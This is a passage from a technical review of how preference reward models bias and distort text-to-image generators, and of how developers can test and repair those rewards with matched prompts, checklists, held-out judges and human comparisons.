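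Race had a more uniform effect. HPS and ImageReward scored pictures of White people highest on average and pictures of Asian people lowest, whether the prompt described the person as honest or dishonest. These two rewards also turned most of the people in the first experiment White. PickScore showed a weaker version of the pattern and caused little racial drift. The agreement between the two halves of the study, along with the reversed search, is strong evidence that the scores caused the racial changes. The second half doesn't explain the sexualized images, because its matched pictures don't compare more and less revealing clothing.

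The matched pictures aren't perfect controls, since some also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. The first half has limits too, because one-step generators learn to imitate slower models and have biases of their own, and searching over noise is not the same as training. The race classifier relies on CLIP, as do HPS and PickScore, so optimization could have shifted the classifier's output more than a human viewer's perception. That is unlikely to explain most of the shift, because ImageReward is built on BLIP and had nearly as large an effect as HPS. The people in the images don't exist, so a classifier can only estimate how viewers would perceive them.

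### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) traced a different bias, toward attractive faces, from people's votes to trained generators. They told 47 participants that every face was AI-generated and had them rank faces in sets of four, but two faces in each set were real photographs. Comparing only the real faces removes most differences in image quality, and participants still tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher. The effect was smaller but remained when participants were asked to rank by fidelity or quality instead of aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their ratings may partly reflect the order they had already chosen.

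Preference rewards show the same pattern. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 face photographs along 40 attributes, such as hair color and age, and measured how each reward's score changed. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for HPSv2.1, HPSv3, PickScore and MPS, from 0.49 to 0.68. For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30, possibly because the instructions to ImageReward's annotators emphasized fidelity over personal taste. The editing program could have changed other things along with attractiveness, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness labels on two sets of unedited photographs, at 0.35 on each.

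This bias can override a direct request. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α initially generated faces that matched the prompt, with an average of 0.15 on an automatic attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 received the same prompt throughout, yet its score rose as the faces moved further from the prompt.

The study also covers training, which the experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator trained on PickScore both produced more attractive faces as training continued. The face generator's output also became younger and more female, and faces often changed from non-White to White. PickScore had caused little racial drift in the noise experiments, so a reward that passes a test in one setup may fail in another.

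The direction of gender drift also depends on the prompt. When Mannering and colleagues optimized 300 face portraits with HPSv2.1, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. With the occupation prompts in the earlier study, HPS shifted images in both directions at similar rates, while ImageReward mostly shifted them from female to male. A developer who tested a reward only on portraits, or only on occupations, would misjudge its gender drift.

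Mannering and colleagues propose a simple correction to the score:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

Here S is the original score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness. They choose β₀ and β₁ so that the corrected score stays close to S but reveals as little as possible about A. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. It is suitable only for prompts that don't mention attractiveness, and it depends on a predictor trained on particular people's taste. They haven't shown that training on the corrected score produces more ordinary faces.

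### Requests for blur, darkness and anger

Users sometimes want pictures that are blurred, gloomy, discordant or sad. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether rewards and generators accommodate these requests. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions, adding to each two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or negative emotion. Ten generators, most from 2025 or earlier, then produced one image for each original caption and one for each rewrite.

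The researchers scored both images under both prompts, which tests the generator and the reward model separately. Under the original caption, the gap between the two scores shows how far the generator departed from its usual polish. Under the rewritten prompt, the image that followed the request should score higher, and if it doesn't, the reward model is wrong. For one prompt that called for a noisy, badly lit picture, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the image that complied and 11.56 to the clean one.

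A VLM judge, whose ratings agreed well with people's, decided which image fit the rewritten prompt better. The table shows the percentage of the time that each of three scorers picked the right image. The emotion columns come from a separate test in which an editing model changed only the expression on a happy face.

| Scorer | Rewritten prompts | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5 | 96 | 79 | 95 |
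| ImageReward | 76.2 | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

BLIP was never trained on preference votes. Its success shows that even a small, older network can recognize the requested qualities, so the prompts weren't too hard. HPSv3 did worse than guessing in every column. When the prompt described an angry person, it scored the happy face higher 81% of the time.

The first column probably overstates how well some scorers did. The paper's other figures imply that the rougher image was the right answer in at least about nine-tenths of the pairs, so a scorer that always favored blurry pictures would have done very well. The emotion test is better evidence that BLIP was responding to the prompt. This imbalance can't explain HPSv3's result, because the imbalance would have helped any scorer that didn't already favor polished images.

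PickScore picked the right image for 85.1% of the rewritten prompts, even though it sexualized women the most in the noise experiments. ImageReward was less accurate on this task and sexualized women far less, but it turned most Black subjects White. Developers can't rank these rewards from safest to least safe, because each one fails differently.

Guo and colleagues also compared HPSv3's scores for 2,928 real photographs with its scores for clean generated versions of the same subjects. A language model had judged each photograph to be blurred, grainy or otherwise rough on purpose, and the prompt described that style. The clean versions were generated without the style description but still scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale from roughly 0 to 15. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15.

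### How generators respond

DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, rewriting the ordinary caption to request a style brought its image no closer to that style. Judging by HPSv3's score, it hardly responded when the prompt requested something rough. The score fell by 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1-dev and 9.4 for Nano Banana, a commercial model from Google. Nano Banana also kept the subject recognizable, so it was following the prompt and not just producing bad pictures.

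Training on a reward doesn't always have such a strong effect. Guo and colleagues tested the two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Liu and colleagues had trained with Flow-GRPO, one on GenEval's object checks and the other on PickScore. HPSv3's score fell by 5.2 points for the base model, 4.9 for the GenEval version and only 2.8 for the PickScore version. But the PickScore version still moved toward the requested style about as often as the base model did, so training had weakened its response without removing it.

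DanceFlux also had trouble generating unhappy faces. The researchers inserted "happy", "sad", "angry" or "fearful" into 30 otherwise neutral prompts and used BLIP to measure the expression. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness and 0.27 for anger, while FLUX.1-dev scored about 0.5 for both. In a conference poster, Guo and colleagues describe how this can weaken a picture's message. Given prompts about war, pollution and censorship, DanceFlux drew the requested subjects but made them look polished, and the criticism mostly disappeared. Guo and colleagues present this as their own interpretation of the images.

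### The case for a pleasing default

Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favor general taste by default, but they object when it keeps doing so after the user has explicitly requested something else. The argument for such a default is that most people want attractive pictures, blur and bad lighting are usually mistakes, and a service without further information should choose what pleases the majority. Guo and colleagues also point out that most of the qualities they tested, such as darkness and negative emotion, are artistic choices, and that photographers sometimes use even blur deliberately.

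They add that users who keep getting polished pictures may come to see their own requests as wrong and adjust their taste to what the model produces. The experiments don't measure users' behavior, so they don't test this concern.

An image generator can probably follow unusual requests without getting worse at ordinary pictures, since Nano Banana follows them and also produces high-quality conventional images. Google hasn't explained how it trained the model, so other developers can't learn from this result how to match it or what they would have to give up. But the objection to unusual styles is much weaker once a generator can do both. A pleasing default is a reasonable way to fill in what a prompt leaves open, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the prompt says.

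### The "AI look"

Ordinary images show the same tendency toward polish. Users call it the "AI look", meaning bright, shiny pictures with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. Krea, which makes image-generation tools, tried to avoid this look in a model it released in 2025 with Black Forest Labs (BFL), the developer of FLUX. The announcement, BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls the model "opinionated" and says its training was meant to avoid oversaturated textures.

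Krea blamed the look partly on the aesthetic predictors that developers use to choose training images. It singled out the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which it said favors women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. An independent audit, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this. It examined the predictor's scores for about 1.2 billion captioned images. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to reach the common cutoff of 6.5, and images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. In a collection of paintings, about 40% of portraits scored at least 6, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. The audit didn't measure blur, softness or brightness, so that part of Krea's account rests on its own observations.

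A mild bias can grow large if several stages of development share it. Suppose 10% of the available pictures have a heavily blurred background, and a filter keeps them twice as often as other pictures. Their share rises to 18%. If the next two stages favor them by the same factor, it reaches 31% and then 47%. Similarly, according to a summary of a 2026 talk by Krea (AI Engineer, 2026), choosing attractive images too often changes what a model produces, even if each filtering decision seems reasonable.

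Krea's other explanation is that preference rewards average together people with different tastes. Suppose half the voters love fashion photography and half love minimalist drawings. Each group gives its favorite style a 2, the other group's favorite a 0, and a glossy compromise a 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a fashion fan picks the compromise over a fashion photograph 31% of the time, and a minimalism fan does so 77% of the time. The compromise therefore wins 54% of the votes against fashion photographs, and the same share against minimalist drawings. A generator trained on these votes would learn to produce the compromise, even though neither group likes it best. The filters behind HPSv3, which discard pairs that annotators disagree about, would remove much of the evidence that the two groups exist.

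Krea responded by training on a narrower, more consistent taste. When Guo and colleagues tested FLUX.1 Krea, it followed requests for unconventional styles better than any other FLUX model in their study. That fits Krea's explanation, but the model also started from a rawer version of FLUX than the public FLUX.1-dev, and the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

Krea (2026) says that most image models still tend toward something "polished, safe, and nice". For the company's next model, Krea 2, Lee and colleagues used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, because a low score can reflect deliberate blur. They also removed AI-generated images after finding that even a small share of them biased the model's output. They give no figures for either decision. They later fine-tuned the model on a small set of highly aesthetic pictures chosen by hand. They evidently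 wanted to choose the model's style themselves rather than let a filter determine it.

### A check with matched prompts

These studies suggest that a developer can check any reward or trained generator by using prompts that differ in one attribute and comparing the images from before and after optimization. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) tests image rewards with such prompts, which describe a person baking and change only the person's ethnicity and gender. The table adapts the idea to the failures described above.

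| What to look for | Matched prompts | What optimization should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualization | A woman, or a man, holding a book | The amount of clothing, equally for both |
| Demographic drift | A doctor, a nurse or a pilot, with no race or gender given | The mix of people across many images |
| Beautification | An attractive, or an unattractive, face | The difference between the two sets of faces |
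| Forced cheerfulness | A happy, or an angry, person at a bus stop | The difference in expression |
| Loss of style | A street scene, with or without heavy grain and deep shadow | The difference in style |

The developer should generate each image twice from the same starting noise, once with the base model and once with the trained one. That way, each pair shows what training did to a particular picture. For an attribute such as gender, the figure to calculate is the difference between the two changes:

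gap = (after − before, for women) − (after − before, for men)

In the PickScore experiment, the gap in flagged images between the genders was 19 − 7, or 12 percentage points. If few images lost their flag during optimization, a test with 200 pairs of images for each gender would measure a gap of that size to within about 6.5 points. That is precise enough to detect the problem but not to compare two similarly bad rewards. The change for each gender matters as well as the gap, because a generator that undressed men and women equally would have a gap of zero.

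Classifiers can check thousands of images, but people should label a few hundred of them, including some generated after optimization, when a classifier is most likely to be wrong. It helps if the classifier doesn't share a network with the reward. Reviewers should also describe some images without seeing the prompt or knowing which model made them. Their descriptions might mention things that a classifier for skin or race won't detect, such as an extra person in the background or a mood that doesn't fit. If a word becomes much more common in these descriptions after training, it is worth investigating.

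A control run shows how much change to expect from optimization in general. In a noise search, the control can use a reward unrelated to people, like the one Abdel Magid and colleagues used. For a trained generator, an earlier version trained on something simple, such as object counts, would serve a similar purpose.

If the check finds a problem, the next step is to score the matched images under each of the matched prompts. A reward that gives the happy face a higher score even when the prompt includes "angry" is at fault. If the reward ranks the images correctly, the cause is more likely the generator's training data or another part of its training, and replacing the reward won't fix the problem.

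## Testing whether images meet the intent

Developers use matched prompts to check for side effects they already suspect. They also have to find out whether the trained generator gives users what they wanted more often than the base model does. To do this, they collect realistic prompts, set the terms of the comparison, score the images with measures that training didn't use, run blind comparisons with people, and examine the failures, usually in that order. The results help them decide when to stop training and which version to keep.

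### Prompts and a fixed comparison

The test prompts should resemble what users will type and should not appear in the training data. Ban and colleagues took their 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts from requests on Arena, a public site where people vote between two images. A language model first removed editing requests, prompts that weren't in English, prompts that depended on obscure names, and very short prompts. The filter helped training, but very short prompts leave the most to interpretation. A generator could do well on the remaining prompts and still handle "a bat in a box" badly, so the rejected prompts should have a small separate test.

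Results can also depend on where the prompts come from. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, warn against judging generators on only one slice of data, such as a single set of capabilities. The best FLUX.2 model that Ban and colleagues trained won 66.0% of comparisons with its base model on Arena prompts, but 60.1% on 791 prompts from MMRB2. They think the MMRB2 prompts are easier and leave less room for improvement.

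Both models should run with the same resolution, number of denoising steps and prompt rewriter. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people checked images generated from complicated prompts, and rewriting those prompts raised the share of fully correct FLUX.1-dev images from 15.3% to 29.5%. If only the trained model had a rewriter, the developer would credit training with the gain from rewriting. The judge should still receive the user's original words, because a rewritten prompt may contain details the user never asked for.

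### Scorers that training did not use

A held-out scorer is a reward model or judge that was not used in training. Existing preference rewards are the easiest to use. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) used several of them to compare methods that raise PickScore during image generation. One method, DNO, raised PickScore from 0.218 to 0.289 but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.23 to 5.08. HPSv2 and ImageReward both rose, so a developer who had checked only those two would have missed the drop in aesthetic score.

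The method that Kim and colleagues propose raised PickScore further, to 0.315, and also raised the other three scores. So a large increase in the optimized score doesn't by itself show hacking. Agreement among these scorers isn't strong evidence of progress either, since PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP and may share mistakes. A faithfulness checklist provides more independent evidence because it tests the image's contents one item at a time.

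### How a checklist works

TIFA, a method from 2023, uses a language model to break a prompt into questions with known answers. A vision-language model then answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match:

score = (1/N) · Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the expected answer and âᵢ is the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

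The Davidsonian Scene Graph, or DSG, also dates from 2023 and takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson. It adds a record of which questions depend on others. *Arena-T2I Hard* builds its checklists in the same way and gives the example of "a red cat sitting on a blue chair":

1. Is there a cat?
2. Is the cat red? (depends on 1)
3. Is there a chair?
4. Is the chair blue? (depends on 3)
5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? (depends on 1 and 3)

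Suppose the image shows a red dog on a blue chair. Question 2 doesn't apply, because there is no cat. A judge might still answer yes because the animal on the chair is red, and it might answer yes to question 5 for a similar reason. The image would then score 4/5 even though its main subject is missing. To prevent this, the program skips questions 2 and 5 if question 1 fails and counts them as failures, which lowers the score to 2/5.

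The rule gives a lot of weight to questions about whether something exists. In one of the paper's examples, the requested image is the god Vishnu under a sacred tree. Gemini 3 Flash detected the tree when it answered the 33 questions separately, but not when it answered them all at once. Without the tree, the image also lost credit for green leaves and for sunlight coming through the branches, so one changed answer removed three points.

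The *Arena-T2I Hard* benchmark has 310 long prompts with about 30 questions each. Scores for eleven commercial generators ranged from 0.523 for Ideogram 3 to 0.855 for Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro. On DPG-Bench, an older set of checklists, the same systems scored between 0.89 and 0.97.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the benchmark's checklist questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote a second set, every score fell by 0.05 to 0.09. Grok Imagine moved ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Image by 0.001, and no system moved more than one place. The ranking seems fairly robust, but scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, so a developer should use the same questions for every version of the generator.

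### A picture that passes every question

The instructions for writing these checklists forbid questions about anything the prompt doesn't mention or imply. This prevents invented requirements, but it also means the checklists can't detect most things the image adds beyond the prompt.

Suppose a library needs a picture for a summer reading poster, and someone types "a woman asleep on a park bench with an open book on her chest". Image A shows this scene, except that the book is closed. Image B matches the description exactly but also has three empty wine bottles under the bench.

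| Question | Depends on | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a woman? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is she asleep? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Is there a park bench? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is she on the bench? | 1, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Is there a book? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Is the book open? | 5 | No | Yes |
| 7. Is the book on her chest? | 1, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 6/7 | 7/7 |

The library could probably use image A. In image B the woman seems to have passed out drunk, yet it has the higher score. Three more questions would reveal the difference:

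| Further question | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image free of prominent things that the prompt didn't request? | Yes | No, there are bottles |
| What seems to be happening? (asked without showing the prompt) | A reader has dozed off | A woman has drunk too much |
| Would removing anything unrequested change what the picture conveys? | No | Yes, removing the bottles |

The first question is close to one that Ban and colleagues use, and it catches the bottles. It would also flag a harmless fountain in the background, so they ask it only for prompts they label strict, about 31% of their training set. The park prompt excludes nothing explicitly, so under their rules it would probably count as neutral and get no question about additions. The second and third questions separate the fountain from the bottles. Whoever answers the second shouldn't see the prompt, because knowing what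 the user asked for makes it easy to overlook what else the picture suggests.

Another approach is to subtract points for mistakes visible in the image. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) counts unmet requirements and "active errors", such as geometric artifacts, separately. All four generators it tested had more active errors than unmet requirements. Nano Banana Pro, the best of them, averaged 0.8 active errors and 0.5 unmet requirements per prompt. The test used only 48 prompts, but the result suggests that checking only for requested items can miss many of a good generator's faults.

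Some additions look reasonable in a single image and are a problem only because they recur across many. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes a check in which a vision-language model answers the same four yes/no questions about unrequested visual styles for every test image. If the share of yes answers rises during training, the generator is learning to add these styles when prompts don't request them.

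### When a benchmark drifts

Developers also use public benchmarks to compare their results with other people's. GenEval, released in 2023, has 553 prompts and checks the resulting images with an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. In the original tests, GenEval's judgments matched people's on 83% of images.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators and more than 23,000 human judgments. The table shows the percentage of images scored as correct by GenEval and by people for five of the generators, without prompt rewriting.

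| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

Benchmark drift is a growing gap between a benchmark's scores and human judgments. On GenEval, the gap reached 17.7 points for Gemini. GenEval scored Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, while people rated Gemini slightly higher. The gap grew because newer generators' pictures look less like the photos used to train GenEval's object detector. Dining tables in COCO, the training set, usually have chairs or people around them, and the detector labeled a bare table from a newer generator as a bench.

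Drift also hid how easy the benchmark had become. With rewritten prompts, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, which left little room to measure improvement. Later evidence supports this. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged that 190 satisfied the prompt. *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists similar GenEval scores for Janus-Pro-7B, a small open model (0.80), and Nano Banana Pro (0.83).

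This casts doubt on very high GenEval scores, such as the 0.95 that Liu and colleagues reached by training on the benchmark. Gemini scored only 0.75, although people judged 93% of its images correct. Liu and colleagues' model probably learned, in part, to draw objects in ways the detector recognizes.

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model and uses harder prompts. Each of its 800 prompts has between 3 and 10 "atoms", meaning objects, counts, attributes or relations. When people checked the images, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts got 85.3% of atoms right, but it got every atom right in only 35.8% of images. Errors add up across a prompt, so if each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of images across this mix of prompts would have no mistakes.

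The benchmark's scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per atom and uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The main score for an image is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If four atoms each have a probability of 0.95 and a fifth has 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.61, so one clear failure lowers the geometric mean more. The geometric mean isn't the percentage of correct images, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 out of 100, but people judged 31.0% of its images entirely correct.

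Scores have risen since. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 63.4 for Nano Banana 2 and 84.3 for the paper's own system, GenRevisit, which can generate or edit up to five images before submitting one.

GenEval 2's scores may also drift from human judgment as generators change. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision-language models as judges. When asked a single question about the whole prompt, each model agreed with people less on images from generators released after it. Asking about one atom of the prompt at a time reduced the drop. The official scorer, Qwen3-VL, dates from September 2025 and is now older than many of the generators it scores, so its verdicts need to be compared with people's again.

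### Checking the judge

Overall accuracy can make a weak judge look good. In the human check of judges for *Arena-T2I Hard*, the right answer was yes for 70% of the questions, so a program that always said yes would have been right 70% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B recognized 99% of the correct items but only 49% of the wrong ones. The stronger judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, recognized 81% to 85% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong items recognized matters more because the test is meant to find failures.

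When a judge compares two images, their order can affect its choice. Ban and colleagues show each pair in both orders. An image that wins both times gets a full win, and a split decision counts as half. Their first combined recipe had a win rate of 64.2% over 1,000 prompts, with 204 clear losses. If a clear loss means losing in both orders, about 49% of the pairs were clear wins and 31% were split. If the judge had chosen the first image in every split pair, showing each pair only once would have given the trained model a win rate of 80% with its image always first and 49% with its image always second.

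The measured improvement depends on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4 gave the trained model a win rate of 56.1%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, from a different developer, gave it 64.2%. Both judges favored the trained model, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than either figure alone would suggest.

Related judges are a more serious problem, because a generator or an image-selection program can exploit the weaknesses of the judge that later grades it. In GenRevisit, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B answers the benchmark's questions about each candidate during the search, and the system submits the candidate with the best score. The benchmark then grades that image with the same model and formula. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran the official scorer, the average matched their own to six decimal places. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the system also scored 98.4 on the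 original GenEval, which uses a detector. But the benchmark score of 84.3 also includes any gains from exploiting the judge's mistakes, and measuring those gains would require a human check.

Training and testing can also be connected in less obvious ways. Ban and colleagues trained with a Qwen judge and tested with a Gemini judge, but Gemini models also wrote the training checklists and rewrote the test prompts. They also used GPT-5.4 and human votes, which makes the results more convincing.

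### Blind comparisons with people

*Arena-T2I Hard* reports a blind comparison with 1,899 votes. Voters saw two images side by side in random order and had to choose one, without knowing which model made which or seeing the automatic judge's verdict. They compared a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on a checklist and PickScore together, with several alternatives. The table gives the trained version's win rate against four of them, in percent.

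| Opponent | People | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Trained on PickScore | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 63.0 | 77.3 |
| Trained on ImageReward | 95.5 | 77.5 |

In every row, human and Gemini judgments favored the same model, but by different margins. Gemini's judgments showed the last two opponents as equally weak, while people judged the ImageReward model to be far worse than the other. Gemini's judgments would therefore not have helped a developer choose between those two.

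Live votes provide another check. On Arena, the best FLUX.2 model from Ban and colleagues has a rating 69 points above its base model. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is about 60% here, between GPT-5.4's 57.2% and Gemini's 66.0%. For Ideogram 4, the gain was 19.5 points, or about 53%, while the judges had given 55.3% and 62.3%. The match isn't exact, because Arena ratings come from votes against many different models and from users' own prompts. Still, both judges overestimated the improvement to Ideogram 4.

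People may also choose the prettier picture in an overall vote, as described earlier. To test for intent, the developer can ask voters which image better fits the request, ask separately which one looks better, and include "neither is acceptable" as an answer. The people who wrote the prompts are the best voters, since they know what they meant.

### How many prompts are enough

For a win rate p measured on n prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

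±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a win rate of 64%, this gives:

| Prompts | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.3 |
| 200 | ±6.7 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 |

With 1,000 prompts, a win rate of 64% is clearly better than 50% but not clearly better than 63%. Ban and colleagues report an interval of 61.7% to 66.6% for their 64.2% win rate. This is slightly narrower than the formula gives because split decisions count as half a win, which reduces the variance.

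The margin covers only the choice of prompts. Scores also vary with the starting noise. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that, with one image per prompt, this noise moves a benchmark score by about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Using four images per prompt halves the effect. Training again with the same recipe could also produce a different generator, and Ban and colleagues trained each of theirs only once. If the judge is biased, adding more prompts does not correct the bias.

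Choosing the best of several saved versions also biases the measured win rate slightly upward. If five versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest win rate measured on 1,000 prompts would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when every version is tested on the same prompts, and a final test of the chosen version on new prompts removes it.

### Reading the failures

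Models with similar win rates can have different problems. Two of the FLUX.2 models that Ban and colleagues trained won 64.2% and 63.5% of comparisons. They had 204 and 234 clear losses, but only 92 of those were on the same prompts. Someone has to look at the images to find out what each model does wrong. The researchers did this with 205 failures before revising their reward.

A reviewer should start with clear losses but also sample some wins, because a judge may reward the exploit. The reviewer should describe what is wrong in plain words before sorting the cases into types, and set aside mistakes that the base model also makes. Prompts with a high trained reward and a low held-out score are especially likely to reveal an exploit.

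### Warning signs and when to stop

The developer should make these comparisons throughout training and plot them against the trained reward. Several patterns suggest hacking:

- **The trained reward rises while held-out scores stall or fall.** When *Arena-T2I Hard* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone, HPSv3's score rose by 33% and the checklist score fell by about 14%.
- **Attractiveness and faithfulness separate.** When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 only on their preference reward, its images stayed at least as attractive as the base model's but won fewer than half of the comparisons on faithfulness, and the share kept falling.
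- **The gain disappears with a different judge or different prompts.**
- **One unrequested feature becomes more common**, such as stray lettering, extra people or a particular kind of light.
- **Images from different prompts or different starting noise become more alike.**

None of these is conclusive by itself. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, training on a checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% without raising PickScore or HPSv3, which could mean that the images followed their prompts better without becoming prettier. A drop in an aesthetic score may be desirable if users asked for rough or gloomy pictures. Examining the failures usually shows which explanation is right.

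The best time to set the stopping rule is before the run begins, when no one is attached to a rising curve. Ban and colleagues compared saved versions after 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 rounds and kept the one with the highest win rate against the base model. A stricter rule would also reject any version that falls below the base model on faithfulness, and would end the run after two checks in a row without improvement on the held-out measures. Sometimes no version passes. The FLUX.2 run on the preference reward alone never did better than about a tie with the base model, and faithfulness was already declining, so keeping the base model was the sensible choice.

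## Repairing the reward with checklists, detectors and vetoes

A reward that makes a generator worse is often missing something users care about. The developer can study the bad images, add a score for whatever the reward missed, and train again from the base model. Ban and colleagues repaired their reward for FLUX.2 this way. The reward they had learned from votes wasn't enough by itself, so they added two checklists. They then examined the improved model's failures and wrote detectors for recurring faults. They also trained versions with a part of the reward left out or changed, which gives a fair idea of what each part contributed.

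### Votes and two checklists

The votes compare images from more than 100 generators, and the reward built from them measures general appeal. Ban and colleagues repeated the training with earlier versions of this reward, which had learned from fewer votes, and kept both checklists. The generator beat the base model in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward had learned from about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set of about five million. A team with 100,000 votes could therefore get most of the improvement.

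A checklist of yes/no questions measures faithfulness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 182,230 of these questions for the 10,000 training prompts, and some depend on others, as in the red cat example. The vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answers them during training. The checklist is a poor reward by itself. After training on it alone, FLUX.2 won only 36.6% of comparisons with its base model, and its images lost detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery.

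The constraint checklist covers things that shouldn't be in the picture. One user asked for a round, ultramodern logo with no background for a YouTube channel called MaurzTV. The faithfulness questions are whether the name is visible, whether the logo is round and whether it has space-related elements. The constraint questions are whether the background is completely plain, whether the image keeps to a logo style instead of drifting toward a photograph, and whether it has no prominent details that the user didn't request. A yes always means the image complies, so the program can score both checklists the same way.

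### Why constraints apply only to strict prompts

Another user typed "cat in red moccasins" without specifying a setting, so the generator has to invent one. A checklist question about unrequested details would count a rug or a garden against the image, and training on that question would teach the generator to leave the background blank. The same question is reasonable for "top down pixel trader space ship with no background", because the user has ruled out a setting.

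Ban and colleagues therefore used the constraint score only for prompts labeled strict. There were 3,140 strict prompts (including the spaceship), 4,443 neutral prompts and 2,405 open prompts (including the cat). When they applied the constraints to every prompt, the win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5%. In one published example, that version removed some unwanted decoration but also made the background flat white.

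The gate depends only on whether a prompt is strict. People checked 400 prompts, and the labels matched their judgment of strictness for 89.5% of them. People considered 122 of the prompts strict, but 22 of these had another label, so the constraint score would not have applied to them. Of the 120 prompts labeled strict, people judged 20 not to be, and on such prompts the generator would learn to leave out details the user might have welcomed.

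If a neutral prompt explicitly forbids something, the checklist includes a question about it, but the published formula uses constraint scores only for strict prompts. When a neutral prompt rules out cars, the reward therefore reflects that ban only if the faithfulness checklist asks about cars.

### Adding scores that use different scales

A preference score can vary by several points from one image to the next, while one item on an 18-question checklist changes the faithfulness score by only 0.06. If the program added the raw scores, the preference reward would decide almost everything. Ban and colleagues first put each score on a common scale:

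z = (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation

The total is then

R = z_pref + z_faith + g·z_constr

where g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 for any other. An image that is one standard deviation better than average on any active score gains one point. They gave the three scores equal weight and did not tune the weights.

*Arena-T2I Hard*, from an overlapping team, had already combined two scores in a similar way, but normalized them within each prompt's group of images. Training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore alone lowered its checklist score by 1.1%, and training it on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both raised PickScore by 3.5% and the checklist score by 10.5%, compared with a 6.8% rise in the checklist score when the checklist was the only reward.

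Adding more rewards doesn't always help. Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2 with the recipe from *DiffusionNFT*, which combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP and adds GenEval and a text-reading reward during some stages. The resulting model won only 29.0% of comparisons with its base model. None of the five rewards checks a long prompt item by item or penalizes unrequested objects, so together they missed much of what the checklists measure.

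In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) condition the generator on several reward scores during pretraining, rather than optimizing a single total. They argue that training on one reward afterward harms variety and faithfulness to the prompt.

### Two detectors and a veto

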